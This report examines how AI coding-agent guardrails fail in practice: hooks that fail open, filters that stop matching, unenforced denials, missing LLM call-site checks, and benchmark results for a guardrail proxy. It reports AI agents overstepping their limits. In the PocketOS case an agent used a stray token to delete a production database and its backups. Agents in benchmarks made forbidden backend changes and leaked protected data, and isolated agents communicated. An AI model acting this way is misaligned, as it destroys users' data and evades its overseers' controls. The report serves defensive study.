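An update can stop two parts from working together. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 123 failures from the issue trackers of eight systems. They included only failures that require an upgrade to occur, not bugs that a fresh installation of the new version would also have.

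In 77 of the 123 cases, the old and new versions handled stored data or network messages in incompatible ways. Often one version could not read what the other had written. Sometimes it could read the data but misinterpreted it. For example, an older client of the messaging system Kafka sent a request with one field set to "default". The newer server read the field correctly but interpreted it to mean that no expiry time would be needed, then failed when it later tried to use the missing expiry time.

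These failures were unusually severe. Of them, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in the broader sample that Yuan and colleagues studied. Of the 112 failures with enough version information, 70 were found only after the new version's release. Cassandra, a distributed database, had special upgrade tests, yet almost 80% of its upgrade failures were found after release.

Many of these upgrade failures would have been easy to trigger. Close to 90% did not depend on special timing, and none needed more than three machines. Half occurred when testers combined an upgrade with standard stress tests and default settings. Zhang and colleagues' testing tool, DUPTester, reused existing tests in this way and found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. However, it triggered only five of the 15 known failures they tried from their collection, because the existing tests did not cover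 the necessary inputs. Running the real versions together reveals failures that separate tests miss, but only in the operations tested. A guardrail's live tests are therefore worth repeating after each update to the host or the hook.

### What the percentages measure

These percentages are shares of reported failures. The researchers did not count the connections that worked, so the percentages do not give the probability that two conforming parts will fail when connected. The figures also depend on how the researchers selected their cases.

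| Finding | Cases counted | Effect of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 55 incidents came from interactions between systems (Tang and colleagues) | Public reports from three cloud providers | Providers typically report only their most severe incidents |
| 120 of 360 issues were cross-system interaction failures (Tang and colleagues) | Serious, resolved issues that named at least two of seven systems | The search favoured problems between systems |
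| 44 of 48 catastrophic failures involved faulty error handling (Yuan and colleagues) | Serious failures in the issue trackers of five systems | Errors that the software handled correctly do not appear |
| 77 of 123 upgrade failures came from incompatible versions (Zhang and colleagues) | Issues found by searching for "upgrade" | Users who simply returned to the old version may not have filed a report |

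The 20% figure therefore does not mean that one in five guardrails will fail in its host. Such figures depend heavily on which cases a study includes. For example, Zhang and colleagues collected only upgrade failures, but they count just seven upgrade failures among the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled at random.

For guardrails, the most important bias is that people are more likely to notice and report visible failures than silent ones, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 120 failures in their open-source cases, 89 (74%) appeared as crashes, hangs, or jobs that failed or would not start. They point out that any test that triggers such a failure will reveal it, without a special check of the result.

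When a guardrail fails open, the user may not notice, as with Ana's deletion hook. Silent failures are therefore probably more common among guardrails than in these collections, and a test that only checks for crashes would miss them.

### A network rule that nothing enforces

In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, a network rule can fail silently. Applications run in small units called pods, and an administrator can submit a NetworkPolicy, a rule that states which pods may communicate. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a network plugin has to implement these rules, so a policy has no effect if the plugin doesn't support them.

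A Kubernetes administrator can create a network policy without a network plugin that enforces it, but the traffic the policy forbids will continue to flow, even if the policy is written correctly. According to minikube's *Network Policy*, this applies to a standard installation of minikube, a tool for running Kubernetes on a single computer. Similarly, a hook that appears in a settings file but never runs has no effect.

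Installing a network plugin does not guarantee that Kubernetes network policies will be enforced. Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes one plugin, Flannel, that does not support these policies at all, and others that implement only part of the specification. Project members therefore wrote tests that send real traffic. Each test starts nine pods and first checks that every pod can reach every pod, including itself, which makes 81 connections. It then applies a policy, tries all 81 again and compares the results with what the policy should allow. Without the first round as a control, a connection that never worked would look like one the policy had blocked.

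The project calls these conformance tests, but they check whether traffic gets through, so they are close to live end-to-end tests. They exposed a fault in the OVN Kubernetes plugin, which kept blocking legitimate traffic after the tester had deleted every policy. A later tool, Cyclonus, used the same approach with a much larger set of automatically generated policies. Its developers found problems or unexpected differences in almost every plugin they tested. All the issues found in two of the plugins, Antrea and Calico, had been fixed by the time the project published its account.

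## Where do agent guardrails fail although their interface is correct?

Bug reports and product documentation describe hooks that return the right decision when a person runs them by hand but block nothing in use. Most of these cases come from Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor whose agent also runs hooks. None of the failures required an attacker. The cases show how each step in running a hook and enforcing its decision can fail, but not how often this happens.

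### How Claude Code treats a failed hook

Claude Code blocks a tool call if a hook exits with code 2 or prints a valid denial. If the hook fails in any other way, Claude Code continues by default. Anthropic's mid-2025 documentation already described this use of code 2.

A broken hook rarely exits with code 2, because most programs report failure with code 1 and a shell returns 127 when it cannot find a command. The default of letting the agent continue suits hooks that check code style or send notifications, because few users would want a broken notification to stop their agent. But the same default applies to a hook that guards against deletions.

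The table below shows how Anthropic's current rules apply to a command hook that runs before a tool call. "Continues" means the call moves on to the host's normal permission checks.

| What the hook does | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with code 2, whatever it prints | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ends with code 0 and prints a valid denial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ends with code 0 and prints broken JSON | Continues | Blocked |
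| Ends with code 0 and prints plain text or nothing | Continues | Continues |
| Ends with code 1 and prints a valid denial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ends with code 1 or 127 and prints no JSON | Continues | Blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit | Continues | Blocked |

One exception is that on Windows without Git Bash, a command hook that fails can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same failure lets the call through.

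Developers who build their own host with Anthropic's Agent SDK can write hooks as functions in their program. If such a function exceeds its time limit, the host blocks the call. If it failed in any other way, the host always ran the call until 3 November 2026, when Anthropic added an option to block it. A hook can also get its decision from an MCP tool server. If that server isn't connected, the call continues, because `onFailure` covers only command and HTTP hooks.

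### Hooks that the host never loads

Claude Code's `--bare` option for scripted runs skips hooks, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81*. A team could therefore test its hooks in an interactive session, but none of them would run in a nightly job that uses `--bare`.

Scripted runs can also skip hooks that a project defines in a sub-agent's own file, in addition to those in the settings files. Claude Code runs a sub-agent's hooks only after the user has accepted the trust dialog for the folder, and starting a scripted session does not count as acceptance.

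Cursor's *Hooks* describes similar gaps in Cursor's cloud agents. These agents run the hooks stored with a project but not those in the user's home folder. They also sometimes start in a read-only environment, where no hooks run. The agent cannot change files there, but a hook meant to keep it from reading secrets would not run while it explores the project.

A host can also stop running a hook that has already worked. In the Cursor forum thread *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a user reported that a hook stopped working after an edit to its configuration file. Staff replied that Cursor should pick up such edits automatically, but that its file watcher seemed to miss some edits made during a session. The user got the hooks to load by changing the command that started them, then found that Cursor was passing them the project path in a Unix format that does not work on Windows.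 As a result, the hooks ran, exited with code 0 and produced no output.

### Filters that stop matching

An update to the host can disable a guardrail that nobody has changed. In older versions of Claude Code, a hook with the filter `mcp__brave-search` ran for every tool of the `brave-search` server, because the filter matched any tool name that contained it. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195* describe this as a bug. Since that version, this filter matches only a tool with exactly that name, so the hook never runs until the user changes the filter to `mcp__brave-search__.*`.

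The right filter also depends on how the user installed the server. If a server named `db` comes with a plugin named `my-plugin`, its query tool appears as `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`, so a filter written for the plain server name never matches it.

Claude Code can start shell commands through the Monitor tool as well as the Bash tool. Before version 2.1.314, a hook limited to the Bash tool did not cover commands started through Monitor. A conformance test of the hook's script bypasses the tool filter, so it would not detect this gap.

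### Eleven hooks that reportedly never started

A space in a folder name can stop a hook from starting. Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes issue 81458 in Claude Code's public issue tracker, where eleven `PreToolUse` hooks reportedly missed 6,865 invocations in a single session. Each time, the session recorded exit code 127 and the tool call went ahead.

These figures are second-hand. Todd Mercer is a pen name used by the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells a service for connecting agents to other software. Several hooks can run before one tool call, so there may have been fewer than 6,865 unguarded calls. It is unclear from the account whether the hooks would have denied any of them.

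The explanation does fit Claude Code's documented behaviour. The configuration gave the script's location without quotation marks, in a form like this:

```json
{ "type": "command",
  "command": "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/guard.sh" }
```

The host passes this text to a shell, which inserts the project's location and splits the result at spaces. If Ana's project were in `/home/ana/my shop`, the shell would look for a program called `/home/ana/my`, find none and return exit code 127. Mercer notes that Claude Code's `/hooks` menu can still list such a hook, and that the script can still work when the user runs it by hand.

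To fix the problem, the user adds `"args": []` to the entry and writes the variable with braces, as `${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}`. The host then fills in the project's location and starts the script directly instead of through a shell. Mercer also recommends a small wrapper script that checks for the programs the guardrail needs, such as `jq`, and exits with code 2 if one is missing. `onFailure` misses this case, since a script without `jq` may appear to finish normally, but it does cover the case in which the wrapper itself cannot start.

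Windows-style line endings can cause the same error. The Japanese post *PreToolUseがfailed with non-blocking status code 127になったときにやったこと* describes a familiar hook that began to fail with code 127, although the file existed, was executable and named its interpreter correctly. The developer traced the failure to the line endings, which add an invisible character to the interpreter's name. Before finding the cause, the developer removed the hook and worked without it.

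Updates can also prevent every hook from starting. In *hook failed*, a user of the coding agent Qoder reports that all command hooks stopped working on Windows after an update in April 2026. Even a script that only exited successfully failed when Qoder called it, although it worked from the terminal.

### A hook that denied by hand and allowed in use

In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user on Windows reports that hooks failed to keep the agent out of a private folder, even with `failClosed: true`, Cursor's equivalent of `onFailure: "block"`. The hook script returned a denial when the user ran it by hand with a sample request. But when the user asked the agent to read files in the folder, the agent succeeded with four different tools. The user concluded that Cursor had never started the hook.

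According to a Cursor staff member, however, the hook was running. On Windows, Cursor's command-line agent put an invisible character (a byte-order mark) in front of the JSON message. The script could not parse the message, and its error-handling code returned "allow". Because that was a valid response, `failClosed` had no error to catch.

The sample request was a test double that differed from the real host's message by one character. After the user changed the script to remove that character, the hook blocked the real agent's access to the folder. The earlier live test had shown that the guardrail did not work, but the user needed more information to find out which part had failed.

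The host's own checks can also produce the wrong decision. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to apply the same path checks to copy and move commands whether they use the program's name, as in `cp`, or its full path, as in `/bin/cp`.

### Denials that the host does not act on

The bug report *beforeShellExecution hook* describes a hook that a user of Cursor 2.5.17 wrote to block `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The hook blocked a plain `git push`, but when the agent then combined the push with a commit that had a multi-line message, the push went through.

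The script had decided correctly, but it copied the blocked command into its reply without escaping the special characters. A simplified version of such a reply looks like this:

```
{ "permission": "deny",
  "agent_message": "Denied: git commit -m "Fix prices" && git push" }
```

In JSON, the quotation mark before `Fix` ends the message early and makes the reply invalid. Cursor could not parse the reply, so it ran the command without a warning. The user argued that Cursor should deny the command in such cases, or at least ask. A staff member agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks and passed the report to the team. Until Cursor changed this, the staff member recommended the user's workaround of building the reply with `jq`, which escapes special characters.

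Cursor's current documentation lists a `failClosed` setting, which blocks the action if a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. It is off by default, so users have to turn it on to get the behaviour that the staff member considered right for security hooks. Better conformance tests could have caught this problem before use. A sample command with quotation marks would have exposed the fault in the script, and a malformed reply from a stub would have shown how the host handled it.

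According to *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, a fast hook in Cursor 3.11.19 can print a valid denial and exit before Cursor has read it. Cursor then receives partial or empty text and runs the command. Concurrent tool calls make this more likely. The user who reported the fault found it as far back as version 2.0.4 but not in 1.7.54.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested that hooks wait about 50 milliseconds before exiting. They also advised that, until a fix ships, users not rely on a deny hook alone to stop risky commands. Someone who tests the hook script at a command prompt would see the whole denial every time.

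Claude Code can also miss a denial. If the user's shell profile prints a greeting when the hook starts, the greeting comes before the JSON and Claude Code treats the whole reply as plain text. It counts the run as a success without a decision, so `onFailure` does not help. A hook can also exit and leave its decision to a background process. If that process prints "deny" after Claude Code has stopped reading, the tool call goes ahead.

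Even a well-formed reply that arrives in full may have no effect. Cursor's format for `preToolUse` replies includes "ask", which should make Cursor check with the user, but Cursor does not currently enforce it. A conformance test that only compares replies with the format would still pass.

### Actions that take an unguarded path

A sandbox can cover paths that a hook misses, but only if it starts. The March 2026 release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83* introduce the setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit with an error if its sandbox cannot start. Without the setting, Claude Code continues to run without a sandbox.

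Some protections cover less than their names suggest. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added the setting `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes three built-in tools for writing and editing files refuse locations outside the working folders. The setting doesn't cover the shell, so it would not stop the `rm` command that deletes Ana's archive. Isolation between agents can also be incomplete. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

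In late April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used an unguarded path to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The incident was widely reported, and the AI Incident Database reproduces the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

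An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's service. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent had found the access token for this request in a file unrelated to its task. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

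Crane blamed both companies. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports his allegation that Cursor's documentation advertised "destructive guardrails". This does not show which guardrails were active or which part of the system failed. Crane writes in his own post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the agent explained afterwards which safety rules it had ignored. If the model could ignore these rules, they were probably prompt instructions, which no host enforces.

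Railway had a feature that delayed deletions for 48 hours, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes the company's admission that deletions through its API took effect immediately and could not be undone. The agent used the API, so the delay did not apply. Testing the delay on a path that had it would not have revealed this gap. Railway recovered the data and closed the gap.

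### Should a broken guardrail stop the agent?

The main argument for failing open is availability, because a guardrail that fails closed can stop people from working when it has a bug. In May 2026, a user reported in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* that Cursor 3.4.17 blocked actions whenever a hook returned `null`, which earlier versions had treated as "allow". The user marked Cursor as unusable, and staff confirmed that this was a bug and that `null` should be treated like an empty reply.

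A faulty hook can also prevent its own repair. *Hook Exit Codes*, a guide to Claude Code hooks, warns that Bash returns code 2 for a syntax error, the same code a hook uses to deny an action. One missing word in a script can therefore block every call the hook covers. If the hook covers all tools, the agent can no longer read or edit files to fix the script.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to hooks that run when Claude finishes a task. Blocking at that point sends Claude back to work, but Claude cannot repair a hook that will not run, so `onFailure` has no effect on these hooks. Some security developers also favor availability, letting the agent continue when a hook fails. *Cursor hooks API*, for example, documents a security integration that sets `failClosed` to false.

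One reply is that people notice a lock-out and can usually end it. A Claude Code user can correct the settings file in a text editor or start a session with hooks disabled, although only an administrator can disable centrally managed hooks. A guardrail that fails open is easier to overlook. If Mercer's account is accurate, the session continued despite thousands of missed invocations.

The two failures also differ in severity. Blocking a harmless call delays the work, while allowing a forbidden one may destroy data permanently. This favours failing closed for hooks that guard against irreversible actions and failing open for hooks that format code. Claude Code and Cursor let users choose either behaviour for each command hook, but users who install a guardrail without knowing about this setting usually get the default meant for less important hooks.

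A host could instead ask the user whenever a guardrail fails, as suggested in the `git push` report. This works only if someone is there to answer. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has had a setting for unattended work that denies any call that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt.

Failing closed also depends on the host detecting the failure. Both hosts treat an empty reply as no objection, but a reply may also be empty because Cursor lost the denial, or because a script without `jq` could not read the command. A stricter interface contract could require an explicit "allow" from every guardrail and treat an empty reply as a failure, but this would cause more lock-outs. It also would not have protected the Windows user's private folder, because that script returned "allow" for a request it could not read.

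## How many of the checks in agent software are adequate?

Bug reports cannot show how common inadequate checks are. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically searched for such checks in the source code of 40 popular open-source agent systems, about 13.4 million lines in total. The systems include Codex, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and OpenHands, but not Claude Code or Cursor.

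The researchers examined all 496 places they found where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. They call these places LLM call sites. At some, the model chooses the next tool, and at others it writes code for the program to run. At a few, it judges whether an action is allowed, which makes the call part of a guardrail. Of the outputs, 48% either influence which operations the program carries out or run as code. In 73% of those cases, no person sees the output before it takes effect.

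### Three levels of assurance

The code of a conventional function determines its behavior, so developers can test it and then rely on it. But a model's reply can vary between runs, and text the agent has read, such as a web page, can influence it. The surrounding program therefore has to guarantee whatever the rest of the code depends on. Weng and colleagues call these guarantees the contract of the call site. A contract can cover the inputs to the call, the wording and settings of the request, and the replies the program accepts. For example, it may require that the model name only tools the program offered.

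The researchers also classify each constraint in a contract by how strongly the program enforces it:

| Assurance level | What the program does | Example for Ana's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | `CLAUDE.md` forbids deletions outside the project |
| Code-checked | Tests for a violation, then rejects or repairs it | A hook denies the deletion |
| Capability-bound | Gives the model no means of violating the constraint | No tool available to the agent can delete the folder |

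In a running system, a correct hook can fail to start, and removing one tool achieves little if another tool can delete the same folder. Weng and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in claiming that a code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug and that a capability-bound one never fails.

The 40 systems implement 5,017 constraints. About 70% are code-checked, 8% are capability-bound and 22% are prompt-only. Some constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, have to stay in the prompt because no code can check them. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concern the form of the reply, which code could easily check. For example, in TradingAgents, a financial trading system, the market analyst's prompt calls for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code only checks that the reply contains a tool call.

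### Deriving a contract without the code

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent standard for what each call site should check. They used four language-model agents, each with access to different information:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the call has to achieve, leaving out how the program currently checks or formats anything.
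2. The second agent received only this description and derived the expected contract. It could include a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would occur without it. The constraint also had to accept every legitimate reply and not repeat another constraint.
3. The third agent received only the source code and extracted the constraints that the program implements.
4. The fourth agent compared the two contracts. It counted an expected constraint as satisfied only if the program enforced it at the right stage, at the required assurance level and on every path.

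Three of the paper's authors checked all the results from most steps and samples from the two largest. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. On whether the expected constraints were sound, the first two's agreement was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1 and 0.60 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when reviewers nearly always agree, if almost every item gets the same label, as happened here. The reviewers corrected errors and added constraints the agents had missed, but they started from a model's list instead of writing their own.

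### Many checks, few complete contracts

At 82% of the call sites, the program has code checks both before and after the call. But only 26 of the 492 call sites that the researchers could score (5.3%) satisfy their whole expected contract, and the median site satisfies a third of its contract. The stakes are higher at call sites whose output can steer the program or run as code. Of these, 91% have checks both before and after the call, but only 5.8% satisfy the whole contract.

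The gap is widest for checks on replies. Programs enforce 97% of their existing reply constraints in code, but 72% of the reply constraints they should have are missing or inadequate. Many programs check whether a reply has the right format but not whether its content is acceptable. For example, a correctly formatted request to use a tool the program never offered could pass.

The 5.3% figure is strict because a call site fails if even one constraint is unmet. Across all call sites, programs satisfy 37% of the expected constraints. If each constraint had an independent 37% chance of being satisfied, a contract with four constraints, which is typical, would be fully satisfied only about 2% of the time. The share of unmet constraints, 63%, therefore gives a better sense of how much is missing.

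Both figures depend on which constraints the second agent chose. Adding one demanding constraint to every contract would lower the 5.3% without changing the 82%. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints. All four agents also ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a bias in that model could affect every step.

The researchers considered whether details of the code had leaked into the expected contracts through the first agent's descriptions. Reviewers marked 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. This is evidence that the agents did not simply copy the existing checks, but the list of constraints could still be too demanding. Even if half of the unmet constraints were unnecessary and were removed, programs would fail to satisfy 46%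 of all the remaining constraints.

### Where the checks fall short

Most of the 1,697 gaps are checks that exist but do not cover everything they should. Of all the expected constraints, 39% are only partly covered, 15% are missing, and 4% have a check that comes too late or is too weak. For another 5%, the program permits exactly what the constraint forbids. Weng and colleagues found ten recurring patterns that account for 99% of the gaps, and several of these patterns could weaken a guardrail.

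Checks that hold only on the main path account for 101 gaps in 28 systems. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, limits the model to one action per reply, but only when the model uses function calls. A test that uses function calls would pass without checking the other formats.

Another 138 gaps arise because the program runs an action without checking that it offered that action to the model. The agent Goose, for example, accepts the names of tools that it did not offer. A further 90 arise because the program gives the model more authority than its task requires. In OpenManus, a model that only needs to make plans can also delete them.

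Fail-open handling accounts for 146 gaps in 30 systems. In these cases, the program responds to an invalid reply by using a default value or treating the failure as a normal result. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a similar weakness in its check for inappropriate topics. The check asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". A lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer therefore counts as approval.

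### How a failed check becomes permission

In Gemini CLI, fail-open handling can disable other guards as well. Google's *Policy engine* describes three possible decisions on a tool call: the host runs the call on `allow`, blocks it on `deny`, and asks the user on `ask_user`. When no user is present, the host treats `ask_user` as a denial.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* also lists a security check, `security.enableConseca`, which is off by default. It uses a language model to generate and enforce policies based on the user's prompt. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a paper from Google, proposed a design with the same name. In that design, a model writes a policy for each task using only trusted information, such as the user's request and a list of known email addresses. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy, so instructions hidden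 in an email cannot influence the decision.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype on 20 office tasks. The agent completed 12 tasks on average with the policies in place and 14 without any policy. The prototype stopped the agent from forwarding emails when the user's task did not call for it. The researchers made up the tasks themselves and describe the results as preliminary.

The enforcer that Weng and colleagues found in Gemini CLI appears to be the one behind Google's optional setting, though they do not name the setting. It differs from the published design because a model, not ordinary code, judges whether each tool call complies with the policy. The program then handles the model's reply like this:

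```
Reply can be parsed       →  allow, deny or ask_user, as the model answered
Reply is empty            →  allow
Reply cannot be parsed    →  allow
Request to model fails    →  allow
```

If a tool has no policy, the model evaluates the call against an empty one. The code can return a decision at six points, and at five of them it allows the call.

Gemini CLI has two later guards that block a call if a safety checker throws an error. But the enforcer turns each of its own failures into an ordinary `allow`, so no error reaches these guards. A safety checker can return only `allow`, `deny` or `ask_user` (Google, 2025), and none of these values means that the check failed. The enforcer could still have returned `ask_user` or thrown an error.

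Requiring the host to cancel a call after an error solved the problem in the formal example, but it is not enough if the guardrail hides its errors.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this defect. The enforcer would pass a conformance test in which the model replies normally, and the later guards would pass one in which a stub throws an error. Even a live test could pass if the model was working. To find the defect, a tester would have to make the enforcer's model unavailable and then attempt a forbidden but harmless action.

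### Which gaps matter at runtime

A gap in a contract does not necessarily make a system unsafe, so Weng and colleagues also checked by hand which gaps could be exploited in practice. They counted a gap as exploitable only if a bad value could come from an attacker or a model error, reach the defect in normal use, and take effect without another check stopping it. They call this sequence a threat chain.

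This screening removed 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps (83%). The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before the model replied and did not affect how the program later used the reply. Other working checks stopped another 303. The rest included gaps that could only cause a failed run or a poorer result, and gaps in values that no security-relevant code used.

That left 290 exploitable gaps, but many of them did not cause the danger. For example, a program might fail to check that a reply is non-empty while the real threat is a harmful command. The researchers found that enforcing the missing constraint would break the threat chain in 48 cases and narrow it in 66. These 114 gaps make up 7% of the original total. Counting contract gaps therefore greatly overstates the danger, and counting guards also overstates how well the software is protected.

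The number of gaps in a pattern also says little about how many of them matter:

| Pattern | All gaps | Exploitable gaps | Gaps whose repair would break or narrow the threat chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the call not checked | 330 | 7 | 3 |
| Content of the reply not checked | 253 | 81 | 20 |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Action not checked against those offered | 138 | 26 | 23 |
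| Check on the main path only | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| More authority than necessary | 90 | 15 | 10 |

The low figure for fail-open handling is surprising given how easily it can disable a guardrail. The screening rules may partly explain it. They exclude defects that require a non-default setting, which seems to rule out Gemini CLI's enforcer. They also cover only bad values from attackers or model errors, while a guardrail may fail open because a network connection drops. The figure therefore does not show that fail-open guardrails are rarely a problem.

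Several gaps can share a cause, so the researchers grouped the 114 gaps into 60 mechanisms, each of which a single fix could address. They rated 30 of these mechanisms critical or high in severity. In tests, 38 of the 60 triggered, 36 with a real model and two without needing one. The 38 were spread across 19 of the 40 systems.

One of them was in Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers. Its policy engine correctly denied an action in every run, but the code that carries out actions never read the decision. This is a failure of the fifth link, where the host has to enforce the guardrail's decision.

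The other 22 mechanisms did not trigger, but this was rarely because a check worked. In 15 cases the model or a safety system at its provider declined to produce the harmful value, and in three the model did not make the necessary mistake. A developer who switches to a different model could lose this protection without changing any code. In the remaining four cases the researchers could not complete the test. They used one substitute model for all the systems, so the results show that a mechanism can trigger but not how often it would with each system's usual model.

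### Repairing the missing checks

Weng and colleagues then wrote a patch for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms to enforce the missing constraint in code. The patches ranged from one line to 366 lines, and with them in place, none of the original attempts succeeded. This strongly suggests that the attempts had succeeded because the constraints were missing, and it supports these particular expectations better than agreement between reviewers does.

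Stopping the original attempt did not always fix the whole problem. When the researchers tried a variation of each attempt, the patches stopped 35 of the 38. They judged that 23 mechanisms had no known way around the patch. Most of the other 15 needed a stronger sandbox, infrastructure that a patch could not add, or a judgement about meaning that a fixed pattern cannot make.

For three mechanisms, Weng and colleagues also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt. The label removed the effect in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the effect did not occur even without the label. They privately reported all 38 mechanisms to the systems' maintainers, together with the patches.

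## What have end-to-end experiments on guardrails found?

Source code can show that a check is missing, but not how often forbidden actions get through while an agent is working. Several groups ran experiments in 2026 to measure this. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues ran conformance tests and an outcome benchmark on the same guardrail (*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, 2026), so their work comes closest to directly comparing the two methods.

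### One guardrail, two kinds of test

The researchers work at the software company Redpanda. Their guardrail is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the backend service that stores the records. The proxy can deny a tool call, hold it for approval, or narrow it before passing it on. It can also remove records and fields from the backend's reply before the model reads them. For example, if an agent asks for every issue in an issue tracker, the proxy can restrict the query to one project and remove a confidential field from the results.

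The conformance tests check whether the released code applies policies as the researchers' formal model defines them. They compare complete requests and responses, including failures, with handwritten expectations. They also check general properties, such as that rule order makes no difference and that adding a restriction never gives an agent more access. The suite covers 25 obligations in a grid of 352 cells.

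The researchers deliberately broke the code to find out whether the tests could detect faults. The tests caught all 20 faults that changed the behaviour of a single stage and all three that changed the behaviour of the full pipeline. Two other changes had no effect on behaviour anywhere in the grid, so the tests could not detect them.

The conformance suite is strong, but it contains no agent. The benchmark was meant to show how the guardrail changes what agents receive and do, and whether they still get useful work done. Millstone and colleagues treat passing the conformance tests and doing well on the benchmark as separate requirements, because a good benchmark result can't make up for a conformance failure, and a guardrail that passes every conformance test may still not be useful.

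The benchmark began only after the code had passed its conformance tests, which is sensible engineering, so it never included a version that had failed them. The experiment therefore can't show how well conformance results predict outcomes.

### What agents did with and without the guardrail

The benchmark has 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which manages requests to IT departments. The researchers used two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5 and its smaller version GPT-5 mini. They combined models and protective measures in 17 ways and ran each task three times with each combination:

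```
71 tasks × 17 combinations × 3 runs = 3,621 trials
```

Every trial began with a fresh copy of the same records. The main comparison had 852 planned trials with the guardrail and 852 without it. Agents in both groups had six written rules about handling data.

The main security metric is the trace failure. A trial counts as one if protected data enters the model's context, an exact protected value appears in the final answer, or a forbidden change occurs in the backend. The researchers determined all three from recorded data without a model's judgment, but used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the agent had done its task.

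| Share of trials | No rules, no guardrail | Rules in the prompt | Rules and guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

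The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% mostly concerns data that the agents read. Forbidden backend changes, which are closer to the deletion of Ana's archive, fell from 5.5% to zero. The 5.5% matters because it shows that agents made forbidden changes when nothing stopped them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of 24 runs in which no agent tried to write to a protected file, with or without the restrictive policy. The paper therefore does not treat its zero count as evidence of prevention.

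The written rules changed what the agents said far more than what they did. Exact disclosures in the final answer fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, while forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. Someone who read only the answers would have concluded the prompt had solved most of the problem. In another group of trials, a second model reviewed the agent's messages and could replace them, but the trace failure rate was 58.6% because the review came after the agent had read the data or changed the backend.

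Some scenarios appear in only one task and others in as many as 12, so the researchers also calculated an estimate that weights each scenario equally. By this estimate, the guardrail reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This is smaller than the raw difference of 57.4 points but a better guide to the effect across different scenarios. The guardrail did better in 23 scenarios and tied in the other 11 that contributed data.

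Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% without the guardrail to 60.9% with it, partly by design. The policy denies the requested action in ten tasks and holds it for approval in two, but the grading still counts that action as work to complete. Guarded agents fulfilled none of these 12 tasks. Their fulfilment rate was 90.0% on tasks where the call could pass unchanged and 71.7% on tasks where the guardrail had to narrow the call or its result. The call could pass unchanged in only five tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the guardrail would interfere with ordinary work.

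On 20 of the tasks, another model acted as an attacker and adapted its requests over up to 15 turns. Trace failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs without the guardrail and in 2 of 227 with it.

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full guardrail, the final answer still disclosed a protected email address, even though the guardrail had correctly removed it and the agent had never received it. The agents had worked out the address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format.

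### A fault between the guardrail and the backend

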